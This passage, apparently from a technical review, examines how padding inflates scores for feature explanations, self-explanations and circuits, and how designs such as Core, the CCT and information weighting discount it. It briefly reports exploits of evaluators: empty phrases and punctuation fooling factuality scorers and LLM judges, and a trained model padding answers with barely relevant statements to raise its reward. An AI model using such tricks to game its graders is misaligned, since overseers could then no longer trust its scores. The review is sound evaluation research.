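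Chen proposes drawing the marks in inactive excerpts from the same distribution as those in active ones. Then x equals y, so every rule that looks only at the marks scores 0.50 on average. Chen worked this out mathematically but did not build such a test.

### What shuffled explanations can reveal

Chen built a cleaner test for simulation, using 64-token windows of ordinary web text cut so that the strongest activation can fall anywhere in the window. Predicting activity at one fixed position, the same for every feature, scored at most 0.015 on these windows.

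Chen then compared each feature's real explanation with a shuffled one, taken from another feature. Over 49 features, Jev averaged 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with the shuffled ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a smaller open model, averaged 0.194 and 0.019. Both models were therefore using the content of the explanations. Ranking tokens within windows contributed 0.285 of Jev's 0.331.

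Shuffling explanations between features tests whether generalities raise scores. A generality such as "It is silent on most tokens" remains true when the explanation moves to a different feature, so any increase it produces should remain after the shuffle. The low shuffled scores suggest that generalities added very little here, although incorrect details in the shuffled explanations could have hidden a small gain.

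Implied claims, paraphrases and redundant details behave differently. Applying the explanation of the French-city feature to a feature for musical keys makes "It fires on Lyon" as useless as the claim it illustrates. Testing whether such a sentence raised the score requires scoring the same explanation with and without it.

More broadly, Chen recommends treating a score as evidence about an explanation only if it beats the best explanation-free rule on the same test and shuffling lowers it to that rule's level or below. This recommendation concerns the level of the score rather than the ranking of features. Jev averaged 0.478 on Neuronpedia's centred excerpts and 0.331 on the ordinary windows, but ranked the features in a broadly similar order on both (rank correlation 0.73). Chen did not find that the shortcuts had changed which features looked best explained, though with 49 features and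 one scorer, the test could have missed a partial change.

### How far the settings move a score

Any gain from an added sentence has to be distinguished from score changes unrelated to the explanation's quality. Van der Ben and colleagues measured several such changes for sparse-autoencoder features in two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. In one experiment, they drew ten passages at random from the 100 that most activated each feature, generated an explanation and scored it, and repeated this five times. For Pythia, the mean simulation score was −0.12 in the lowest draw and 0.52 in the highest.

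The explanations changed much less than the scores. For one feature, the five draws of passages produced nearly identical explanations, but their simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while the detection score stayed at 0.65. The draw of passages accounted for about half or more of the variation in Pythia's simulation scores, and the design of the sparse autoencoder accounted for less than 7%.

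Some of this instability may be specific to the set-up. The paper defines simulation as predicting activations token by token, but its printed prompt calls for one number per text. A correlation based on a handful of texts would vary widely from sample to sample.

In another experiment, which bears more directly on padding, the researchers had a model paraphrase each explanation three times and scored every version on the same passages. They measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that came from consistent differences between features, so a reliability of 1 would mean the wording made no difference.

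| Score | Reliability across paraphrases, Pythia-160M | Reliability across paraphrases, Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Detection | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Fuzzing | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Rewording an explanation without changing its meaning should not affect its score. It had little effect on simulation and detection scores, but it did change fuzzing scores. A writer could therefore raise an explanation's fuzzing score by trying several wordings and keeping the best one, without learning anything about the feature. The same model wrote the paraphrases and scored them, which may have made the scores look more stable than they would be with a different scorer.

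The paraphrases replaced the original explanation, whereas padding would usually appear alongside it, so the experiment cannot show whether repeating a claim makes a scorer more confident or has no effect. It does show that a fair test of padding must use the same passages for the padded and unpadded explanations, because drawing new passages could change the simulation score more than any added sentence is likely to.

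### Do longer explanations score higher?

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* had an explainer describe 2,240 features from 28 sparse autoencoders under limits of 15, 30 and 60 words. The explainer often exceeded the shortest limit, and the explanations averaged 23, 29 and 35 words. As the limit increased, the share of questions on which a model put three passages in exactly the right order of activation rose from 57.3% to 58.9% to 60.2%. Guessing would get about 17% right.

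Twelve extra words came with a gain of about three percentage points. But the explainer wrote new explanations for each length limit, so the longer ones may have contained more true information. The gain could come from useful detail, redundant detail that helped the scorer, or both.

Boggust and colleagues compared explanations written in ordinary sentences with shorter ones written in a compact notation for patterns. In this notation, one symbol can stand for an exact word, its variants or a whole category of words. For example, the symbol for "54" replaced a sentence about the number 54 as a year, a time or some other numerical reference. The median description was 41 characters long, compared with 139 for one common way of writing explanations.

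The short descriptions scored about as well as the long ones overall. On clarity, they were no worse within a 5% margin for any of the three sets of features, and the same held for detection on one set and responsiveness on another. This suggests that much of the longer text did not help the scorer. However, the notation is also more precise than ordinary English, and the added precision could have made up for lost useful detail.

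Neither comparison changes the length while holding the content fixed. A direct test would take an explanation, add a paraphrase or an implied claim, and score both versions on the same passages with the same scorer. Repeating the test over several draws and with weaker and stronger scorers would show whether redundant detail mainly helps scorers that lack the knowledge to apply the general claim.

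Extra detail can affect people differently from scorers. Boggust and colleagues gave 24 AI experts descriptions of 12 features and asked them to write phrases that would activate each feature, plus one similar phrase that would not. The experts did at least as well with the short notation as with longer descriptions on 9 of the 12 features. One feature fired on variants of "expected to", but its longer description added that the phrase is often used to express anticipation. This led one participant to think that a sentence merely mentioning the phrase would not activate the feature, but it did so strongly.

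On two features, however, people did much better with the longer descriptions. One responded most strongly to days of the week inside full sentences. Many participants who were given only the notation for days of the week wrote a single word, such as "Monday", which activated the feature weakly. The longer description said that the days indicated specific events, and this apparent padding led people to write the longer phrases that the feature responded to.

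## Which tests punish omissions but let additions through?

Researchers test an explanation for omissions by finding something that influenced the model and checking whether the explanation includes it. Adding material rarely lowers the score on such a test, and the safest explanation is a complete copy of the model's input or of the network. Researchers have used these tests on models' explanations of their own answers and on circuits, which are explanations that name the parts of the network responsible for a behaviour.

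### The Counterfactual Test

Language models can explain their answers in plain English, but there is usually no list of the true reasons to compare these explanations with. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) create a reason themselves by inserting a word or short phrase into the input. If the model's answer changes, they assume the insertion mattered, and the new explanation fails this Counterfactual Test if it doesn't mention the inserted text.

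In one example, a model read that a man in a black suit was playing an instrument with his symphony. Asked how this related to the statement "A tall person in a suit", it answered "neutral". When the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit" in the statement, the model answered "contradiction" and explained that a man is not a tall person. The explanation left out the word "blue", which had changed the answer.

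The researchers tried the test on models built from T5, an older language model, using three sets of questions. The highest failure rates ranged from 37% to 59% of all questions, depending on the set. They warn that these are not estimates of how often explanations are unfaithful, because the test covers only one kind of reason and depends on finding words that change the answer. An inserted word might also change the answer indirectly, by making the model rely on a different part of the text, though they expect this to be rare.

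The test checks whether an explanation mentions a word inserted into the input, and it has no penalty for mentioning too much. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that a model can get a perfect result by repeating its whole input word for word. The explanation then always contains the inserted word, so the measured rate of unfaithfulness is 0%, even though a reader who has seen the question learns nothing from the explanation.

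Atanasova and colleagues also tested whether the reasons in an explanation are enough to produce the same answer, but an explanation can pass this test too by copying part of the input. For example, one set of questions asks which of two sentences violates common sense. The researchers replaced the sensible sentence with the model's explanation and checked whether the model still picked the other one. If the explanation just copies the sensible sentence, the input doesn't change, so the answer stays the same.

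Researchers still use the Counterfactual Test. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) used it to compare methods of generating explanations, and counted an explanation as unfaithful if it left out the inserted word. A method could therefore look more faithful just by making explanations longer.

### Giving no credit for mentioning everything

Siegel and colleagues argue that a useful explanation mentions the words that mattered and leaves out those that didn't. They therefore measure whether explanations mention a word more often when it had a larger effect on the answer. They call this the Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT), and its formula is the same Pearson correlation that simulation scoring uses:

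CCT = Σ(I − Ī)(M − M̄) / √( Σ(I − Ī)² × Σ(M − M̄)² ).

Each term in the sums is one insertion. M is 1 if the explanation mentions the inserted word and 0 if it doesn't. I is the word's impact, and Ī and M̄ are averages over all the insertions. To measure the impact, the researchers compare the probability P(x) that the model gave each possible answer x before the insertion with the probability Q(x) afterwards:

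I = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

This also fixes a second problem with the original test, which counts only changes in the top answer. With two possible answers, it counts a shift in one answer's probability from 49% to 51%, an impact of only 0.02, but ignores a shift from 1% to 49%, an impact of 0.48.

Suppose a researcher inserts four words, one at a time, and collects an explanation after each. Two of the words have an impact of 0.8 and change the answer, while the other two have an impact of 0.1 and don't.

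| Inserted words that the explanations mention | Failures on the original test | CCT |
|---|---|---|
| Both strong words | 0 of 2 | 1.00 |
| Both strong words and one weak word | 0 of 2 | 0.58 |
| One strong word and one weak word | 1 of 2 | 0.00 |
| All four words | 0 of 2 | No credit |

In the last row, M always equals its average, so the formula's numerator and denominator are both zero and the correlation is undefined. But if a model repeated its input and left out words at random, its score would approach zero over many insertions.

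The two tests can rank explanations in opposite orders. Siegel and colleagues showed Llama-2 models 20 example questions with human-written explanations, then asked them to answer and explain new ones. The table shows results for the largest model (70 billion parameters) when it answered before explaining.

| Type of question | Answer-changing words left out | CCT |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 29.3% | 0.411 |
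| Common-sense questions with five options | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| Which of two sentences violates common sense? | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The explanations for the five-option questions did best on the original test and worst on the CCT. They mentioned most inserted words whether or not the words had affected the answer. The researchers suggest this is because the explanations were wordy and repeated large parts of the question. The models may have learned to do this from the examples, in which human-written explanations justified the right option and refuted the wrong ones.

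### What longer explanations gain and lose

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to 75 models from 13 families, using the same three types of question. The 34 base models imitated explanations written by people. The other 41 had been trained to follow instructions, and the researchers asked them for explanations at five levels of detail, from very concise to very comprehensive. They also varied whether the model explained before or after answering and whether the instruction-following models saw examples of human explanations.

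The researchers treat an explanation as a classifier that picks out the words that mattered. Let t be the share of answer-changing words that explanations mention, and f the share of other inserted words that they mention. The original Counterfactual Test measures only t, so more mentions can never lower the score. If k is the number of answer-changing insertions divided by the number of others, the correlation between mentioning a word and that word changing the answer is

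√k × (t − f) / √( (kt + f) × (k(1 − t) + 1 − f) ).

Unlike the CCT, the phi-CCT doesn't require the model's probabilities, which some companies don't release. It accounted for 92% of the variation in CCT scores across the experiments, compared with 9% for the original test.

Suppose 10 of 100 inserted words change the answer, and a model's explanations follow one of the four styles below. The last column gives the researchers' other new score, F-AUROC, the area under a curve that plots t against f. For a single style, it equals ½ × (1 + t − f), the same as the balanced accuracy used in detection.

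| Style of explanation | Answer-changing words mentioned | Other words mentioned | Original test (t) | phi-CCT | F-AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 6 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Medium | 8 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Long | 10 of 10 | 36 of 90 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Repeats the whole input | 10 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 1.00 | No credit | 0.50 |

The long style scores higher on the original test and the short style on the phi-CCT, although t − f is 0.6 for both. The phi-CCT penalises the long style so heavily because few insertions change the answer, and that leaves many more chances to mention an irrelevant word than to miss a relevant one. If half of the insertions had changed the answer, both styles would have scored 0.65 on the phi-CCT. Inserted words rarely changed the answer in the experiments either, so the phi-CCT tended to penalise unneeded mentions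 more than omissions.

F-AUROC doesn't depend on how many insertions change the answer. It also rewards a model that can adjust its level of detail, because the curve combines all the styles the model produces on request. A model that could write in the short, medium and long styles above would score 0.92.

The results suggest that length itself affects the scores. Human explanations were shorter than those of the instruction-following models for two types of question and longer for the five-option questions. Base models copied the length of the human explanations. Whichever group wrote longer explanations mentioned more of the words that had changed the answer, and so did better on the original test, but it also mentioned more words that hadn't. On the phi-CCT, the group with shorter explanations scored higher for the five-option questions and for questions about whether one sentence follows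 from another.

Siegel and colleagues conclude that the groups often differed in how much they mentioned, not in how well they distinguished relevant words from irrelevant ones. The groups also differed in training, so adding words to a fixed explanation would provide stronger evidence.

Length doesn't seem to explain why larger models did better on every measure. In the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models mentioned more of the words that mattered and fewer of those that didn't, whereas longer explanations would tend to mention more of both. The researchers caution, though, that larger models may simply be better at giving the reasons a person would give, and on easy questions those could happen to match the models' own.

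These scores penalise padding only when it mentions an inserted word that had little or no effect. They check only whether the word appears in the explanation, so adding a paraphrase or an implied claim that doesn't contain it leaves the score unchanged. If an explanation correctly says that "blue" is irrelevant, the CCT still counts this as a mention and penalises it.

### Why adding parts makes a circuit safer

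Researchers test a circuit explanation by disabling every part of the network it leaves out. This test penalises an explanation for omitting a part that matters, but not for including one that does nothing.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small, a small language model, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The paper identifies a circuit of 26 attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between tokens. Some of these heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from it, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

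The researchers disabled a head by replacing its output with its average output over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removed the information about which name was repeated but kept the grammar. They measured performance by how much higher the model scored the right name than the wrong one, averaged over many sentences. F(M) is the performance of the whole model, and F(C) is its performance when only the circuit C is working normally. The backslash in the criteria below means "without", and K is a set of parts that the researchers disable.

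- Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small.
- Completeness requires |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| to be small for every set K of parts in the circuit.
- Minimality requires that for every part v in the circuit, there is some set K of other parts in it for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

The whole model scored 3.56, and the circuit came within 0.46 of that, achieving 87% of the model's performance. Adding parts to a circuit tends to bring its score closer to the model's, because each added part goes back to working normally. Once the circuit includes every part, its score F(C) equals the model's score F(M), and the faithfulness gap is zero. The whole network is also perfectly complete, since disabling the same parts in two identical networks has the same effect, but calling the whole network the circuit explains nothing.

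Adding a part doesn't always improve faithfulness. Wang and colleagues found heads that make the right answer less likely, and adding one to a circuit that already performs worse than the model could widen the gap. They also tried a simpler circuit that left out these heads and some backup heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, so it matched the whole model at least as closely as their full circuit did.

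The researchers also required completeness because the simpler circuit left out parts that the model used. When they disabled heads at random, or a whole class of heads at a time, the model's performance fell much less than the simpler circuit's, while the full circuit's performance stayed close to the model's. But a more targeted search found sets of heads where disabling them created gaps of up to 3.09 between the full circuit and the model, and similarly large gaps for the simpler circuit.

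### What a minimality test can catch

Faithfulness and completeness both allow useless additions, which the minimality criterion is meant to catch. Wang and colleagues illustrate the criteria with an imaginary model containing two identical circuits, A and B, each able to do the whole task alone. The table adds to their example a part that never affects the result.

| Proposed circuit | Faithful? | Complete? | Minimal? |
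|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A, B and the idle part | Yes | Yes | No |

The set K in the minimality criterion prevents the test from wrongly rejecting the parts of A and B, two circuits that cover for each other. Disabling any one part of either circuit makes no difference on its own, so a simpler test that rejected such parts would reject all of A and B. If researchers first disable B, disabling any part of A destroys the behaviour, which shows that the part is useful.

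GPT-2 small has backups of this kind. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. So a part that seems to be padding may be a backup. The Counterfactual Test has the same problem. If a question already contains a sufficient reason for an answer, inserting a second one may change little, even if the model relies on both.

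The minimality test is lenient, however, because researchers may choose a different K for each part, and a part passes if any choice reveals a large enough effect. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues tested, every part had an effect of at least 1% of the whole model's score of 3.56, or about 0.04, which they counted as a meaningful contribution. Some heads contribute little, as they acknowledge, but readers of the explanation still have to learn about them.

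There is some evidence that some published circuits contain padding. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* describes statistical tests of six circuits from earlier research, including a test for minimality. For two of the circuits, removing 20% of the edges (the connections between parts) hardly affected how closely they matched the model. One circuit, which completes documentation for computer code, passed the minimality test. Some of the removed edges may have been backups rather than padding.

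Researchers can also limit additions by fixing the size of the circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares the faithfulness of circuits containing 5% of the network's edges, and plots how faithfulness changes as circuits grow. At a fixed size, a useless edge takes the place of one that might have helped. However, if a behaviour needs only 2% of the edges, a 5% circuit must include some that the behaviour doesn't need. Researchers could see this in the plot if faithfulness stops improving after 2%.

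Researchers can also test a circuit by using it to predict new behaviour. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 small finds the right name by ignoring the repeated one, repeating both names should confuse it. When they added a sentence that repeated the right name, Mary, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. When the extra sentence instead mentioned John, the name already repeated, the model preferred the wrong name only 0.4% of the time. The prediction came from understanding what the heads do, so listing more heads would not have helped. But the researchers note that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

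### Can a hypothesis pass causal scrubbing by claiming less?

A circuit test checks which parts matter, but not what they represent. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a way to test both. Suppose a network receives three numbers and must output whether the first or the second is greater than 3. A researcher thinks that part A records whether the first number is greater than 3, that part B does the same for the second, and that part C is irrelevant. If this is right and the input starts with 5, replacing A's activation with its activation on an input that starts with 8 should not hurt performance, because both numbers are greater than 3. Replacing C's activation with its activation on any other input should not hurt performance either. Causal scrubbing makes many such swaps at once and measures how much performance changes.

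The test swaps activations only where the hypothesis implies that swapping them is safe, so a researcher can lower the risk of failure by claiming less. For example, the researcher could say that A records the first number itself, rather than only whether it is greater than 3. The test could then no longer swap the activations for 5 and 8. Redwood Research suggests starting with a broad hypothesis that fits the model's behaviour, then making it more specific while checking how well it still fits.

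In the extreme case, a researcher could treat the whole network as a single part that turns inputs into outputs. The test would have nothing to swap, so the hypothesis would pass without explaining how the network works. A researcher could instead describe every part in full and claim that its exact activation matters. The test could then replace an activation only with an identical one, so this hypothesis would pass too, even though it would only be a copy of the network. The score alone therefore doesn't measure how much a hypothesis explains.

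A researcher can also protect a hypothesis by adding a part to the list of those that matter. If the researcher says that C's exact activation matters too, the test can no longer replace it with one from a random input. The score should improve if C does matter, because the addition corrects an omission, but if C is irrelevant, the false claim still doesn't lower the score.

Causal scrubbing can also miss wrong details in a hypothesis. It uses the researcher's account of a part only to decide which inputs' activations should be interchangeable. Suppose the first number in the test data is even exactly when it is greater than 3. Then "A records whether the first number is even" permits the same swaps as "A records whether it is greater than 3", so both get the same score. Redwood Research acknowledges that the test can't rule out every incorrect hypothesis. To tell these two accounts apart,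 a researcher would have to add inputs on which they disagree, such as one that starts with 5.

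## How can a score discount repeated, implied and uninformative claims?

A scorer can leave each padding claim out of the count, give it less weight or treat it as a fault. One of the most developed designs of this kind is Core, which Jiang and colleagues built for biographies and other factual text. It targets the two tricks they had identified: stating trivial truths, and repeating or paraphrasing safe ones. A splitter first lists every claim in a text, then Core selects some of them, and a judge checks only those.

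### How Core selects claims

Core first gives each claim a weight for how much it would tell someone who knows only what is true of almost any subject. Someone has to write this background knowledge down. For biographies, Jiang and colleagues used nine template sentences, including that the subject is a person, breathes, exists and has some abilities. The weight is the information in the claim, given this background:

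w(c) = the smallest value of −log P(c | h) for any h in H,

where c is the claim, H is the list of background sentences and h is one of them. A small model trained to estimate how probable one sentence is given another supplies P. Taking the smallest value means using the background sentence that makes the claim most likely. If "is a footballer" has a probability of 0.01 for a person and 0.05 for a famous person, its weight is 4.3 bits, not 6.6.

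Another model, trained to recognise entailment, checks whether any background sentence entails the claim. If one does, Core is meant to push the claim's weight slightly below zero, so that keeping the claim would lower the total. (The formula printed in the appendix seems to have this condition reversed, but the text makes the aim clear.)

An entailment model also compares every pair of claims, and if either entails the other, Core can keep at most one. This covers paraphrases, which entail each other. Core also checks that each claim follows from its source sentence, because splitters sometimes produce claims that aren't in the text.

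Core then chooses the set of claims with the greatest total weight. Let xᵢ be 1 if it keeps claim i and 0 if it doesn't. The problem is to maximise

Σ wᵢxᵢ

subject to two conditions:

- xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 whenever claim i entails claim j or the reverse;
- Σ pᵢxᵢ ≤ 0, where pᵢ is p − 1 if claim i follows from its source sentence and p if it doesn't.

The condition on pᵢ requires a minimum share of the kept claims to follow from the text. If Core keeps F claims that follow from the text and U that don't, the condition is F(p − 1) + Up ≤ 0, or equivalently F/(F + U) ≥ p. With p at 0.8, at least four in five kept claims must follow from the text.

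The score is the fraction of kept claims that the judge confirms. The weights help decide which claims Core keeps, but every kept claim counts equally in the score.

In one example, a text about the footballer Adil Rami yields nine claims. Eight are true and mostly repeat that he plays football, while the ninth, that he is a centre-forward, is false. The plain score is 8/9, or 0.89. Core keeps four claims: that Rami is a professional, a football player, a centre-forward and a member of a football squad. Three are true, so the score falls to 0.75. A centre-forward is a football player and normally belongs to a squad, so a stricter entailment model could leave only "is a professional football player" and "is a centre-forward", for a score of 0.50.

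### Combined claims, alternatives and false details

When Core must choose between a combined claim and its parts, it keeps the combined claim if that carries more information than the parts added together, which happens when the parts make each other less likely. For example, a splitter might list "the coin landed heads and tails", "the coin landed heads" and "the coin landed tails". The combined claim is impossible, so Core keeps it and drops the other two, and the score is 0 instead of the 50% that the two parts would get alone.

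This defence works only if the splitter lists the combined claim. If an explanation named French, German and Italian cities in three separate sentences and only one was right, it would still score one third, because none of the three claims entails another and Core would keep them all.

Core also removes the credit that a false claim can earn through its true consequences. The explanation that wrongly named German cities scored 3/4 with three such consequences added. All three follow from the claim about German cities, which is the most informative, so Core keeps only that claim and the score falls to 0.

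The drawback is that "German cities" now scores no better than "musical keys", although it is closer to the truth. A false detail can even remove the credit for a true claim. If the splitter lists both "It fires on the names of French cities" and "It fires on the names of French cities, most strongly on northern ones", Core keeps the longer claim, which is false, and drops the true one.

### How Core performed on padded text

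Jiang and colleagues trained Mistral to write in an uninformative or a repetitive style, then ran Core on the texts it produced. The table shows the percentage of claims confirmed without Core and with it.

| Subject | Ordinary text | Uninformative text | Repetitive text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 54.0 → 49.6 | 83.0 → 36.2 | 78.0 → 21.9 |
| Culture and entertainment | 81.5 → 79.7 | 88.7 → 40.4 | 87.9 → 26.4 |
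| Geography | 79.9 → 78.3 | 86.7 → 53.7 | 84.9 → 32.7 |
| Medicine | 83.4 → 71.3 | 83.6 → 4.2 | 87.3 → 1.8 |

Both bad styles scored higher than ordinary text on every subject without Core, but ordinary text always scored highest with it. Core lowered the score of GPT-2's uninformative biographies from 82.2% to 0.7%.

Scores this low probably mean that Core removed nearly every claim, not that the judge found the claims false. If so, an uninformative text scores about the same as one that is wrong throughout, even though only the wrong one would mislead readers.

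The size of the gap depended on the splitter. With the splitter that produces smaller claims, Core gave Mistral's ordinary biographies 48.3% and its uninformative ones 43.6%, a gap of 4.7 points.

The researchers also ran Core on the biographies they had corrupted with false facts and then padded. Without Core, the clean biographies scored 54.0% and the corrupted ones 47.7%. Adding six uninformative sentences raised the corrupted score to 54.2%, slightly above the clean score, and adding ten raised it to 57.0%. With Core, the clean biographies scored 49.6% and the corrupted ones 41.0%. Adding ten uninformative sentences raised the corrupted score only to 42.2%, and adding ten repetitive sentences instead raised it to 43.0%.

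The choice of entailment model made little difference to scores on ordinary text. Scores from three models correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99.

However, the uninformative texts closely matched the padding that Core was designed to catch. The sample sentences that set their style included claims that a person exists, can breathe and has certain abilities, and these claims are also on the list of background sentences. A writer who knew the list could look for obvious truths it omits. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Core cannot guard against every way of inflating a score. They also did not compare its scores with human ratings, which they considered hard to collect reliably. Annotators often work from vague instructions, or from claims that a language model has already split, which may bias them.

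### How much padding Core finds in ordinary text

*DnDScore* describes a later test on biographies by 12 language models not trained to pad. With a standard splitter, Core removed nearly half the claims as redundant or uninformative, reducing the average per biography from 43.5 to 24.0. The score fell only from 33.0% to 32.3%, so these claims had hardly inflated it.

The reason is that the removed claims were only slightly more likely to pass than the ones Core kept. These averages imply that about 34% of the removed claims passed, compared with 32% of the kept ones. If a writer repeats true and false claims equally often, the fraction confirmed stays about the same.

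Redundancy affected the score more when the researchers rewrote each sentence to make sense on its own before splitting it. The rewriting repeated the same basic facts across sentences, and Core lowered the score from 44.6% to 40.9%. Core still missed some repeats, such as several claims in a biography of Dr. Dre that all meant he was a rapper.

### Dropping, weighting or penalising a claim

The padded explanation of the French-city feature scored 0.80 because eight of its ten claims were true, but six of those eight were padding. Four of the six follow from the two true claims in the original explanation. A background list for features could catch the other two: that the feature fires on text related to its concept, and that it does not fire on most tokens. Dropping all six leaves two true claims out of four, which returns the score to 0.50.

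A scorer could instead keep every claim and use its information as a weight in the final average:

score = (total information of confirmed claims) / (total information of judged claims).

Suppose each of the original four claims had a prior probability of 1/8, and so carries 3 bits. Suppose also that the six additions are obvious but not entailed, and that each had a prior probability of 0.95, and so carries about 0.07 bits. If all six additions pass, the score is (6 + 0.44) / (12 + 0.44), or about 0.52.

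A harsher approach is to count unnecessary claims as failures. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) does this in a reward for training language models, where a unit of text counts as a success only if it is correct and necessary. Only two of the ten claims about the French-city feature would count as successes.

| Treatment of the six additions | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them like any other claim | 0.80 |
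| Weight every claim by its information | 0.52 |
| Drop them | 0.50 |
| Count them as failures | 0.20 |

Counting repeated, implied or uninformative claims as failures is the only one of these treatments that gives a writer a reason to leave padding out. But it also penalises helpful restatements, such as explaining "toponyms" as "place names", and lowers the score as much for a harmless sentence as for a false one.

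Weighting slows padding down a great deal. To reach 0.80 again, the writer would need 244 obvious claims instead of six. But it doesn't change which additions help. If the current score is S and the judged claims carry B bits in total, adding a claim with weight w and a probability q of passing changes the expected score by

(w / (B + w)) × (q − S).

As in the unweighted score, adding a claim raises the expected score exactly when q, its chance of being right, is greater than S, the current score. The guess that the feature ignores Paris has a 40% chance of being right, so it would still lower the expected score, from 0.50 to 0.49.

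Reporting the number of confirmed bits would reward that guess, because the guess could add 1.3 bits and could not subtract any. But without a penalty for false claims, this measure would also reward every other guess.

### Why the order of testing can matter

Two claims can overlap heavily even when neither entails the other. Suppose an explanation contains four claims: that a feature fires on "Lyon", "Nantes", "Toulouse" and "Lille". If each claim is true of 1% of features, each carries about 6.6 bits on its own, and the four add up to about 26.6 bits. But once a reader knows that the feature fires on "Lyon", the other claims are much less surprising. If each of those three has a probability of 0.9 given the claims before it, the list carries only about 7.1 bits.

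Core's weights miss this because they take account of the background sentences but not of the other claims. The chain rule of probability gives the correct total:

−log P(c₁ and c₂ and … and cₙ) = −log P(c₁) − log P(c₂ | c₁) − … − log P(cₙ | c₁, …, cₙ₋₁).

The left side does not depend on the order of the claims, so neither does the total. For example, the claims about names, city names and French city names carry 8 bits together. Counted from general to specific, they add 2, 3 and 3 bits.

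But the order of the claims can change the score if one of them is false. Suppose the feature actually fires on the names of German cities. Then the claims about names and city names are true, but the one about French city names is false.

| Order and weighting | Confirmed bits | Judged bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| General to specific | 5 | 8 | 0.63 |
| Specific to general, with weights fixed in advance | 0 | 8 | 0.00 |
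| Specific to general, with weights updated after each verdict | 5.2 | 13.2 | 0.39 |

In the last row, the claim about city names is worth 5.2 bits because the reader already knows that the feature does not fire on French city names, and so has little reason to expect it to fire on any.

Whatever the order of the claims, the reader learns that the feature fires on city names but not French ones. This had a probability of 7/256 beforehand, so learning it provides 5.2 bits. The order affects only how the credit for those bits is divided among the claims.

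Testing claims from general to specific seems fairest, because it gives partial credit for finding the right broad category without letting a writer inflate that credit with extra claims. Any claims added between "names" and "city names" would only split the same five bits into smaller parts. The scorer would need to fix this order, or writers could choose whichever order suited them.

### Weighting claims by importance

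A claim can be informative but not tell the reader what they wanted to know. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) had a language model label claims as vital, okay or less important for answering the user's question, and scored only the vital ones. They were concerned that a text could get the number of planets wrong and still score well by describing the planets correctly.

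For questions with a single answer, falsifying the key fact lowered the ordinary score from 82.6% to 76.6% and the score that counts only vital claims from 72.8% to 48.7%. For open-ended requests, such as a biography, the ordinary score fell by about five points and the vital-only score by about seven. Asking what one feature responds to is more like a question with a single answer, so labeling claims as vital might work well there. Describing everything in an activation is closer to writing a biography, and it may be hard to decide which claims are vital.

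Wanner and colleagues also considered weighting every claim by importance, but left open where the weights should come from. *Beyond Precision* (2026) takes them from a language model, which rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for how central it is to the topic. *MAD-Fact* (2025) has several models answer the same question and gives more weight to claims that more of them mention. This can conflict with weighting claims by how informative they are. Most models would mention that Adil Rami is a footballer because it is widely known, so the claim would get a high weight but tell many readers nothing new.

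Some evidence from training suggests that rewarding relevance helps. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) trained a model with a reward for the fraction of its claims that were confirmed. That fraction rose by 24.7 percentage points, but the model's answers beat the original model's in only 43.5% of comparisons. When the reward also favoured detail, the win rate fell to 36.9%, and the researchers found that the model had added true but general statements that were barely relevant to the question. Rewarding relevance alongside the fraction confirmed raised the win rate to 54.4%, while the fraction stayed 23.1 points above the original model's.

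The relevance reward has to be large enough that relevant claims earn more than true but off-topic ones. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined another reward in which the two earned the same because relevance counted for so little.

A relevance check cannot replace an entailment check. "It fires on some place names" is relevant to what the French-city feature does, even though "It fires on French cities" already implies it. Core can use both checks. One version keeps a claim's weight if the sentence it came from is relevant and sets it to zero if not.

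### When empty phrases change the judge's verdict

Core assumes the judge's verdicts are sound, but wording with no content can sometimes change them. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) studied models that score how well a summary agrees with its source. They looked for word pairs common in high-scoring summaries and built the phrase "the document discusses" from them.

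With four trained scorers, this phrase alone scored more than 0.2 points higher on average than the real summaries it replaced. Adding it to the end of a summary raised the score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting the summary's factual errors did. Averaging doesn't explain these higher scores, because the phrase makes no claim that a judge could confirm.

Ramprasad and Wallace asked GPT-4o-mini directly for a score, and the phrase barely changed its scores. But the model sometimes relied on facts from its training instead of the source. When the source contradicted well-known facts, it scored a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the source was accurate.

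Other language-model judges are less resistant to empty text. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that several judges, including GPT-4o, sometimes accepted an answer consisting only of punctuation or a stock opening phrase. They were grading answers to questions, so they may behave differently when they check an explanation's claims.

Core's own filter may have the same weakness, because it compares claims using models trained to recognise entailment, and one of the scorers that the phrase fooled uses such a model. The filter needs to be tested before anyone relies on it to ignore empty wording.

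### Could these weights work for explanations of networks?

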